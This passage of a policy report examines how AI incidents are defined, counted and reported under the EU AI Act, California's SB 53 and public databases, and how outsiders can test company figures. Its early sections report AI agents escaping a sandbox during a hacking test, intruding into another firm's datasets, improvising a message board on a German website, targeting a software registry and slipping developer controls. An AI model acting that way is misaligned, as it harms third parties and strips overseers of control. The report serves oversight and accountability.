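The EU deadlines start when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour in March, the patient dies in June, and the provider first sees a likely connection in September. The 10-day deadline starts in September, and it may never start if the provider doesn't look into the death. Once a link looks likely, providers don't have to wait for a full investigation, because the Act lets them send an incomplete report and finish it later.

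The meaning of "serious" is also unsettled. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has broadly criticized this. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance to clarify them. For property damage, for example, the draft considers the importance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also states that one purpose of reporting is to provide an early warning system for harmful patterns. That purpose is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes near misses, since they are often the earliest warning available.

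The draft covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care. When the European Commission published it, the reporting rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, the incident rules for those systems will have little practical effect.

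Article 55 of the Act, which already applies, separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under each definition

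According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but the two companies would then disagree on whether to count the event as an incident affecting customer data.

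#### California's SB 53

The intrusion killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could only have qualified as deception of the developer. That category covers a model using deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

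KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this exclusion to cover the test that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion's wording is narrower. By KQED's account, the test measured how well the models could hack, which is different from trying to get them to deceive OpenAI. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased and that the agents deceived OpenAI, since getting past a control doesn't always involve deception. The developer makes these judgements first, and it has little reason to report when in doubt.

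The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, also says the intrusion fell outside the state's disclosure rules. OpenAI announced it publicly anyway, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Neither is the same as a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles reports under SB 53.

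In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would improve on the current text by bringing in some near misses. However, the definition covers only possible harm to outsiders. It would exclude a case in which a model disabled OpenAI's own monitoring but never left the company's network, although that might be just as good a warning.

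#### The EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article does not name the type of harm OpenAI cited. Serious harm to property, or a breach of data protection rights if the datasets held personal information, would fit better than the other categories. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

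By mid-September, OpenAI had not reported two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the second case and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

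Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but the Act's definition is itself narrow. Even if the agents did try to exploit the flaw, an attempt that harmed nobody would be a near miss, which the Act doesn't require companies to report. The case also shows how much reporting depends on the company's own investigation, because an event it can't confirm doesn't get reported.

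The authorities can still challenge a company's interpretation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope.

#### The OECD definition and the public databases

The OECD definition covers the development of AI systems as well as their use and sets no minimum severity. Unauthorized access to another company's datasets would therefore almost certainly count as harm to property or a breach of protected rights. The intrusion would also meet the looser definitions of the main public databases, which accept alleged or potential harm. The databases could record it only because the two companies announced it.

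#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, which don't depend on whether an event was a critical safety incident. It seeks a court order to stop the alleged practices and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

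The complaint also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. There are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have withheld events it regarded as incidents, or it may have used a narrower definition in public, for example by leaving out cases that affected no outsiders. A list of the undisclosed cases, with the reason for leaving out each one, would show which explanation is right.

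SB 53 did not require a report of any of the 80 incidents unless one of them hurt someone or met the deception criterion. The same tests could therefore produce a count of zero, 27 or more than 80.

Other companies' lower counts are not evidence that their models behave better. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models that had disclosed such escapes, according to KQED. Days later, Meta disclosed one too, The Next Web reports. KQED points out that the other developers may have had escapes without disclosing them.

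### How public databases find and count incidents

Public databases can record an event without the company filing a report, but only if someone makes the event public. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository both accept submissions from the public, and AIID keeps a leaderboard to encourage more. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor follows reputable news media.

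| Database | Main source of events | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly based on press reports | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment |
| OECD monitor | News media | Harm that has occurred, plus "hazards", or potential dangers |
| AIAAIC | Submissions and public reports | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from AIID | The same events, sorted by MIT's categories |

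The databases differ greatly in coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 incidents that affected children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. A reader who relied only on AIID would have seen about one in 28 of them. The researchers removed duplicates, so the split also depends on which database they credited when an event appeared in more than one.

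#### One entry for one victim or for thousands

The databases count entries, and an entry can cover any number of victims. AIID gives each new incident a number, but its editors can file later events with the same system, cause and type of harm as "variants" of an existing incident. The count may rise by only one when a faulty chatbot harms a thousand people in the same way, but by two when two newspapers report different victims as separate stories.

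Mengesha and colleagues studied how many conversations with people in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They then looked for matching entries in two databases. For one of these, AIID, they used an AI model to search the entries and estimate how many cases of harm each one described.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
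| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms described in those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates or general reports | 1 | 3 |

The number of incidents rose threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold, or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the row. The largest increase comes almost entirely from two AIID entries, neither of which describes a single event. One is based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The OpenAI estimate is a particularly poor basis for a harm count because it measures distress rather than harm.

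The last row is closest to what most people mean by an incident, but it covers only cases that reached the press, so it greatly underestimates how often chatbots respond badly.

### What a rising number of incidents can show

The most widely quoted totals come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). The total rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

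Like Santoro, Mengesha and colleagues warn that such a rise may reflect wider use or better recording instead of greater danger. In simplified form:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that become entries

The rise from 233 to 362 is compatible with very different changes in the danger of each use:

| Change in use | Change in the share of harms recorded | Implied change in harms per use |
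|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| Doubled | None | −22% |
| Doubled | Doubled | −61% |
| Doubled | Halved | +55% |

Use certainly grew, since ChatGPT alone went from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. That makes the first row unrealistic but doesn't show which of the others is right. Press interest could have raised the share of harms recorded, or editors could have lowered it by losing interest in stories that no longer seemed new.

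People documented at least 362 qualifying events in 2025. Williams and Scurrell treat the rising totals as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the totals would look the same if safety checks had kept pace and journalists had paid more attention.

#### Estimating use and harm separately

To separate the factors, Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimates for the self-harm question. They estimated that chatbots handled 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant conversations badly in 2024, and 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, although their number rose by two-thirds, a pattern they call "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they gave this pattern a probability of 59%, and gave a 10% probability that the problem was getting worse both per conversation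 and overall. In the remaining 32%, the trend was unclear.

This approach is much better than comparing database entries, but the levels it estimates are probably too high. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, not from ordinary use. The estimates also assume that the share of users in distress stayed constant for two years and was the same on every company's chatbot, so the claimed increase in relevant conversations is mostly an increase in users. OpenAI's newer models did better on the same kind of test, so it is reasonable to conclude that chatbots improved, but the estimates don't justify quoting 4 million as the number of people chatbots harmed.

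### Sorting incidents by cause or by harm

There are two main ways to categorize events in a database. Taxonomies of causes describe why an event happened. For example, GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) records the system's purpose, the technology it used and what went wrong technically. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Taxonomies of harm describe the result. The one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones. MIT also has a taxonomy with seven broad areas of risk and 24 subdivisions.

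Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 case at a high school near Baltimore in which an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They classified the cause as unreliable technology. They classified the harm as loss of rights and freedoms because the student was not physically injured. Someone searching the records for physical harm to children would therefore miss the case, while someone searching for technical failures would find it but might overlook that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers responded.

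The choice can also leave the most serious cases out of a category's count. A 14-year-old who had formed a long attachment to a chatbot character died by suicide, and the researchers classed the case as loss of life because they coded the reported outcome. This rule is sensible, but a count of psychological harms would then exclude one of the best-known examples of a chatbot affecting a child's mental health.

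Neither approach is wrong, and a database can use both. AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. But as Sidhu and colleagues note, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a chart of AIID incidents by category may leave out many entries.

#### How often coders agree

Jiao and colleagues measured the disagreement between coders. Two team members independently coded each incident, and the researchers compared their answers on a random sample of 150 incidents before the coders discussed them. They used Cohen's kappa for a yes-or-no question and Krippendorff's alpha for the categories, both of which correct for chance agreement.

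| What the coders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Category of harm | 0.73 |
| Type of failure | 0.67 |
| Whether to mark a plausible worst case | 0.58 |

By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The researchers therefore treat their findings about causes as provisional. Coders had the most trouble with distinctions that required judging blame, such as whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously.

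The lowest score, 0.58, is the most relevant to incident laws. Coders marked a plausible worst case when they could not confirm from a report whether harm had fully occurred, and they often disagreed about this even though they were trained and used the same guidebook. A company has to make a similar judgement when a definition includes or excludes near misses, and it has an interest in the answer. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, so the exact gap between the lowest score and the others means little.

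### Why slow harms rarely become entries

Suppose an employer's software slightly underrates older applicants, and 2,000 of them miss interviews over five years as a result. Each receives an ordinary rejection and cannot tell that the software made the difference, and a journalist has no single event to report. The harm is far larger than that done to a handcuffed student, but it would probably never enter a database.

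AIAAIC requires an incident to be "sudden", which makes its definition a poor fit for gradual harm. The OECD's definition fits better because it includes a "series of events", but its monitor still records only incidents reported in the news. Even if somebody discovered the hiring problem, the databases' maintainers would have to decide when it began and ended, and whether it was one incident or 2,000. Sidhu and colleagues list these as unsolved problems. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm.

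Automatic monitoring can't be relied on to catch the incidents that people don't report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Those were technical faults in services that engineers were already watching. A provider is even less likely to learn from its logs that its software is putting people out of work or slowly making them dependent on a chatbot. For harms that are very common, private or spread thinly across many people, surveys and data from the companies are better than incident reports.

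### The case for a high reporting threshold

Lawmakers have good reasons to exclude minor events. A regulator with a small staff can investigate a few serious cases thoroughly, but it may overlook them among thousands of trivial reports. The OECD monitor, for example, had 77 matching entries on self-harm for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. A low threshold also takes up companies' time and may discourage them from looking for problems, since a duty to report within 15 days of discovery applies only once a company finds one. NHTSA made a similar argument when it stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

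The strength of this argument depends on who has to report. No agency could read a report on every bad chatbot response, but SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, and even if several other companies each had as many, a state office could read a short report on every one. The volume of reports therefore doesn't justify excluding such events from SB 53. Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a detailed account of an escape could help attackers, but the law already exempts reports from public records requests.

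A high threshold also delays information until it is less useful. If the state hears of an event only after it kills someone, officials can't learn from earlier failures that hurt nobody. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". The intrusion into Hugging Face was an example of an emerging risk, and the state learned of it because the companies chose to disclose it.

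The reports companies do file will not give the public much of a statistic either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU has not required its authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether developers kept control of their models or repeatedly lost it in ways that did not meet the definition.

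## How an outsider can test a company's definition

A company can report few or no failures because its system is safe or because its definition excludes most of the harm. The table lists six tests outsiders can use to distinguish between these explanations, roughly in order of the access each test requires.

| Test | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the rate under rival definitions | Published counts by category, or a system that anyone can query |
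| Look for a break when the definition changes | Published figures for several periods |
| Compare with a count of people | An independent survey or register |
| Relabel cases the company marked as fine | A random sample of individual cases |
| Correct for imperfect detection | The same kind of sample, plus the error rates of the company's detection |
| Estimate unseen events from two lists | Two lists detailed enough to match events between them |

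### Recalculate the rate under rival definitions

If a company publishes its counts by category, anyone can calculate the failure rate under several definitions and report the range. If it publishes only a rate, outsiders can sometimes query the system and sort the answers themselves.

The AI startup Oumi did this with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, according to Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. For someone who needs to check an answer, an unsupported one is a failure too. On that definition, the failure rate in February was

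9% + (91% × 56%) ≈ 60%

| What counts as a failure | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 15% | 9% |
| A wrong answer, or a right one that the links don't fully support | 46% | 60% |

AI Overviews improved by the first definition and got worse by the second. Google objected that the test questions, which OpenAI had compiled, contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Oumi also used an AI system to check the answers, and that system can make mistakes.

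Mistakes by graders can make definitions seem to matter more than they do. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's Llama models, which they had attacked with a jailbreak. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

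| Grader | Llama 2: harmful answers | Llama 3: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human reviewer | 4.2% | 5.0% |

HarmBench's low figure for Llama 3 came mostly from fake news and fake reviews that the reviewer considered harmful and HarmBench did not, which is at least partly a difference in definition. OpenAI Moderation's high figure came mostly from 32 refusals that it wrongly flagged, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. An outsider who finds a wide range of figures should therefore read the disputed cases before blaming the definition. Here that would have meant reading only 112 of the 1,040 answers, since all eight graders agreed on the rest.

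The cutoff on a scale can matter as much as the choice of grader. Wan and colleagues had a model score the answers from 1 to 5. The share counted as harmful was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

An outsider can also make the range as wide as she likes by including an absurd definition. The range is more informative if, before calculating the results, she picks definitions that somebody has a reason to use.

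### Look for a break when the definition changes

Suppose a company reports quarterly failure rates of 0.50%, 0.52%, 0.49% and 0.51%. It then raises its reporting threshold, and the next rate is 0.31%. The rate had never moved by more than 0.03 percentage points between quarters, so a drop of 0.20 points suggests that the new threshold lowered it. But the company may also have improved its system that quarter, and an outsider can't separate the two effects using the published rates alone.

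Restating an old quarter under the new definition shows how much of a drop in the failure rate came from the change in definition. If the company applies the new threshold to the last quarter before the change and gets 0.30%, slightly below the newly reported rate, the definition explains the whole drop and the system has become very slightly worse. One quarter is usually enough to show the size of the break, and restating many years may be impossible if the old records lack details that the new definition requires.

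Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, looked for breaks in the figures from Instagram's first four half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The fourth report merged or renamed several categories of removed content. Instagram listed about 33,000 removals for drugs and 12,000 for firearms in the third report, then 146,000 for "restricted goods and services" in the fourth. Removals may have more than tripled, or the new category may include goods that neither of the old ones covered.

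Sometimes an outsider can get a partial answer just from knowing whether a definition widened or narrowed. Instagram widened its category for suicide and self-injury to include eating disorders, yet removals fell from 106,000 to 52,000. If the new category covers everything in the old one, removals under the old definition must have fallen by at least half. That fall could reflect either less harmful content or less enforcement.

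Another easy check is to add up the rows of a single report. In Instagram's first report, the named categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. That report had no row for spam, which was by far the largest category in the second report, so spam may explain much of the difference.

### Compare with a count of people

People can say whether a system hurt them without knowing how the company defines harm. An outsider can therefore compare the company's rate with a survey or another source that counts affected people, after converting both figures to the same unit. The comparison between Meta's prevalence rates and its user surveys showed that this conversion is necessary.

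Suppose a chatbot company reports that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, while 10% of users in a survey say that following its advice harmed them. The figures are consistent if the average user has followed about 100 answers, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. If the company had reported one in 100,000, we would expect only about 0.1% of users to report harm. The survey result would be about 100 times higher than expected, and one possible explanation would be that the company defines harm too narrowly.

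*Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites the 10% figure from a survey of Americans who use AI chatbots. In the same survey, 70% said ChatGPT was helpful. While a company's definition of harm can be too narrow, a survey can be too broad, because respondents may count a disappointing purchase as harm or blame a chatbot for an illness it did not worsen.

Reports from volunteers are even less reliable as a measure of frequency. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 first- and second-hand reports. Such reports can reveal types of harm that a company's count should include, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many users had similar experiences and didn't report them. The reports also need interpretation. Coders agreed every time on whether a report described a death by suicide, but only 73.5% of the time on whether the chatbot had validated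 the person's beliefs.

Outsiders can also use lists of known incidents to test a company's definition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It matches them by type of risk, so a company could get credit for a general warning that doesn't mention the incident. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

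### Relabel cases the company marked as fine

An outsider can test a random sample of the outcomes that the company recorded as successes. Graders who don't work for the company apply a different definition of failure to the sample to find harms that the company counted as successes.

Suppose the company classed 2,000 of 100,000 decisions as failures and the other 98,000 as correct. Outside graders examine 500 of the 98,000 and find that 25, or 5%, were harmful. That suggests the company missed about 4,900 harmful decisions, more than twice the number it counted as failures. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.4% to 7.3%.

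The graders should also note which of the 25 broke the company's own rules. If 10 did, the company failed to detect them, and better monitoring would help catch such cases. The other 15, or 3% of the sample, followed the rules and still caused harm, so only a change of definition would add them to the count.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Two researchers judged 1,000 random posts from 2025, and a third settled disagreements. They found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled only six. The other 21 made up 2.1% of the 994 posts that Bluesky had not labelled. Bluesky caught 22% of the harmful posts in the sample, but because there were only 27 of them, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%.

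The researchers used Bluesky's own policies, so their result measures detection of policy violations. It does not show how much harm the policies allow. To find that out, an outsider could relabel the same posts by another standard.

Outside graders may also lack context. Singh and colleagues agreed well with each other (κ = 0.80), but they saw each post in isolation. They judged only 51% of the posts Bluesky had labelled "rude" to be harmful. Nearly all of these were replies, and Bluesky's moderators may have read the conversations around them.

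#### Sample sizes for rare harms

A random sample can miss harmful cases even when they exist. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with no harmful cases gives an upper limit on the rate of roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random cases, none harmful | Upper limit on the rate | Harms this could mean in a million cases |
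|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit is valid only if graders would have recognized any harm in front of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The limit is not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed seem more common than it is.

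If a random sample would have to be impossibly large, outsiders can search where they expect to find harm. Singh and colleagues selected 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had labelled, and found that 36 (10.7%) were harmful. That rate is five times the one in their random sample and can't be generalized to Bluesky as a whole, but the search helped them discover why the software missed harmful posts. In 22 of the 36 cases, the score for a type of harmful image was just below the level that triggers a label. In the other 14, the software detected something suggestive in the image, but Bluesky had no rule for applying a label. Part of Bluesky's working definition of harm was therefore in its software settings, where someone reading the policy would not see it.

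### Correct for imperfect detection

Companies often find failures with software that misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones. If outsiders know how often it makes each mistake, they can correct the rate in the same way as for AI graders in refusal tests. The standard version is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

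Here *q* is the share of all cases that the software flags. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

Suppose the software flags 0.2% of cases, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9995:

*p* = (0.002 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0015 / 0.4995 ≈ 0.30%

In a million cases, the software flags 2,000. About 500 of those are false alarms and 1,500 are harmful. It misses another 1,500 harmful cases.

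For rare harms, a tiny error in the specificity can ruin the estimate:

| Specificity | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% |
| 0.9995 | 0.30% |
| 0.999 | 0.20% |
| 0.998 | 0% |

Showing that the specificity is at least 0.9995 would take about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, by the rule of three. Samples of human-labelled answers are usually much smaller. In one example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate that about 200 labelled answers would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of 10 percentage points. A range that wide is useless for measuring a harm rate of 0.3%, though it is useful for a model that gets half its answers right.

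The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the grader is hardly better than guessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this denominator for an AI grader marking biology answers. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and using them for both saves money, but in Fiedler's biology test it put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

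If the company won't reveal its software's sensitivity, its other records may set a limit. Agarwal and colleagues suggest counting the posts that a platform first left up and then removed after users reported them. If a platform removed a million posts correctly and made 140,000 such late removals, it originally caught at most

1,000,000 / 1,140,000 ≈ 88%

of the violations. The true figure could be far lower, since many violations go unreported. The limit is valid only if the million includes correct removals by every team and tool, and if the late removals were genuine misses.

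To test the definition as well, outsiders have to measure sensitivity on a sample labelled by a rival definition instead of the company's rules. Harmful cases that the rules allow then count as misses, which lowers sensitivity and usually raises the corrected rate.

### Estimate unseen events from two lists

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can give an estimate of how many events are on neither. Suppose a regulator has a list of 300 incidents, a hospital network has a list of 200, and 40 incidents are on both. The hospitals recorded 40 of the regulator's 300, or 13.3%. If they also recorded 13.3% of all incidents, the total is

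*N* = (300 × 200) / 40 = 1,500

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is about 1,500 incidents in total. The two lists contain 460 different incidents, so about 1,040 are on neither. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of about 1,475, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,100 to 1,850.

The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, serious incidents often appear on both. If that raised the overlap from 40 to 80, the estimate would drop to 750 even though the true number had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for content moderation for this reason. An obviously wrong removal is more likely than a subtle one both to be caught in an audit and to be appealed.

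Both lists must also use the same definition. If 100 of the hospitals' 200 incidents are too minor for the regulator's list, they could not have appeared on both lists. Leaving them out gives 300 × 100 / 40 = 750 incidents that meet the regulator's definition, half the original estimate.

The main AI incident databases meet neither condition. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218. The two define incidents differently, which tends to shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. They also rely on many of the same news reports, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

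The method can work if the lists are good enough. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 excluded runs count as failures. In separate simulations with three logs, the method often failed without any warning. Researchers may also pair the wrong records when they can match them only by what an action did, not by an exact identifier. In one set of simulations, this cut the share of intervals containing the true number from about 95% to 40%.

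Researchers in other fields use more complex versions with several lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), for example, uses overlapping reporting systems to estimate how many deaths none of them recorded.

### Signs of a self-serving definition

These tests can show how much harm a definition excludes, but statistics alone can't prove why a company chose it. An honest company with poor data might choose the same definition as one that wanted to hide its failures. Other evidence can make one explanation more likely.

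One clue is when the company set its definition. A company that sets it before seeing the results can't choose the definition that makes those results look best. A change just after a bad quarter is more suspicious, though bad results also lead companies to find real flaws in their methods. The company should restate the bad quarter under the new definition before it claims to have improved. Even when the definition stays the same, an unusually bad quarter is often followed by a better one by chance.

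Excluding any failures lowers the count, so a lower count alone is no sign of bad faith. It matters more whether the company excludes the same cases from both its failures and its total uses. Suppose an AI service has 1,000 failures in a million uses, and an experimental feature accounts for 300 of those failures and 200,000 of those uses. Leaving out the feature entirely gives 700 failures in 800,000 uses, or 0.0875%. Leaving out only its failures gives 700 in a million, or 0.07%. The first is a reasonable choice of scope if the company states it clearly. The second rate includes the feature's successes but not its failures. Tesla's comparison of its own airbag crashes with tow-away crashes nationwide is similarly one-sided.

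A company's internal figures can provide stronger evidence. The company may have good reasons to keep several measures, but a public claim of safety is harder to defend when its own staff have a broader measure that contradicts it. Meta's user surveys mattered in court for this reason.

Outsiders can most easily check whether a headline figure's name is broader than its definition. SoundThinking called its New York target a "90% accuracy rate", although the formula ignores false alerts. A company can easily correct a clumsy name, so a refusal suggests that the wording was not just a mistake.

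Outsiders' definitions deserve the same scrutiny. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attempts to make AI models produce harmful output. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A campaign group or rival company may also prefer a definition that produces an alarming result. Settling the definition before labelling the cases, as Wan and colleagues did after a trial run, makes it harder for anyone to choose one that suits them.

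### Access to the data

Outsiders could relabel Bluesky's posts because its posts and moderation decisions are public. Even so, Singh and colleagues could retrieve the posts for only 10.7 million of the 15.7 million post labels from 2025, partly because some posts no longer existed. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers usually need the company's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

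The EU is about to create such a right for at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. Unvetted researchers will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is little help for studying private conversations.

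It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. The designation rests on its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, researchers may struggle to get the conversations they need to check OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes the Act's data access as helpful but not perfect.

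The Act also requires annual independent audits, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies select their own auditors. Voluntary testing raises similar doubts. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the evaluators' independence. A company that controls the audit can get a better result without falsifying anything by ordering a smaller sample, which widens the margin of error and makes a problem harder to establish. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want someone outside the company to fix the sample size and other settings in advance.

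Privacy is an obstacle because a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. To address this, outside graders could work on the company's computers and take away only the number of cases in each category. The company could first lock a numbered list of all cases, and the graders could then choose numbers at random, so that the company couldn't hand-pick easy cases. The graders would still need a way to check that the list was complete.

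Tests that rely only on public access can violate the company's terms of service. Repeating Oumi's test takes thousands of searches, and many companies forbid automated queries or collecting results in bulk. Researchers who ignore such terms may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. If they ask for permission, the company can refuse or prepare for the test.

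## What other fields did when the reporting party set the definitions

Organizations in other fields published figures based on their own definitions before AI deployers did. Employers decided which injuries to report, researchers chose which trial results to emphasize, hospitals judged which infections they had caused, and listed companies defined their own measures of profit. In each field, regulators or professional bodies later took away some of these choices, with mixed results.

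### Workplace injuries

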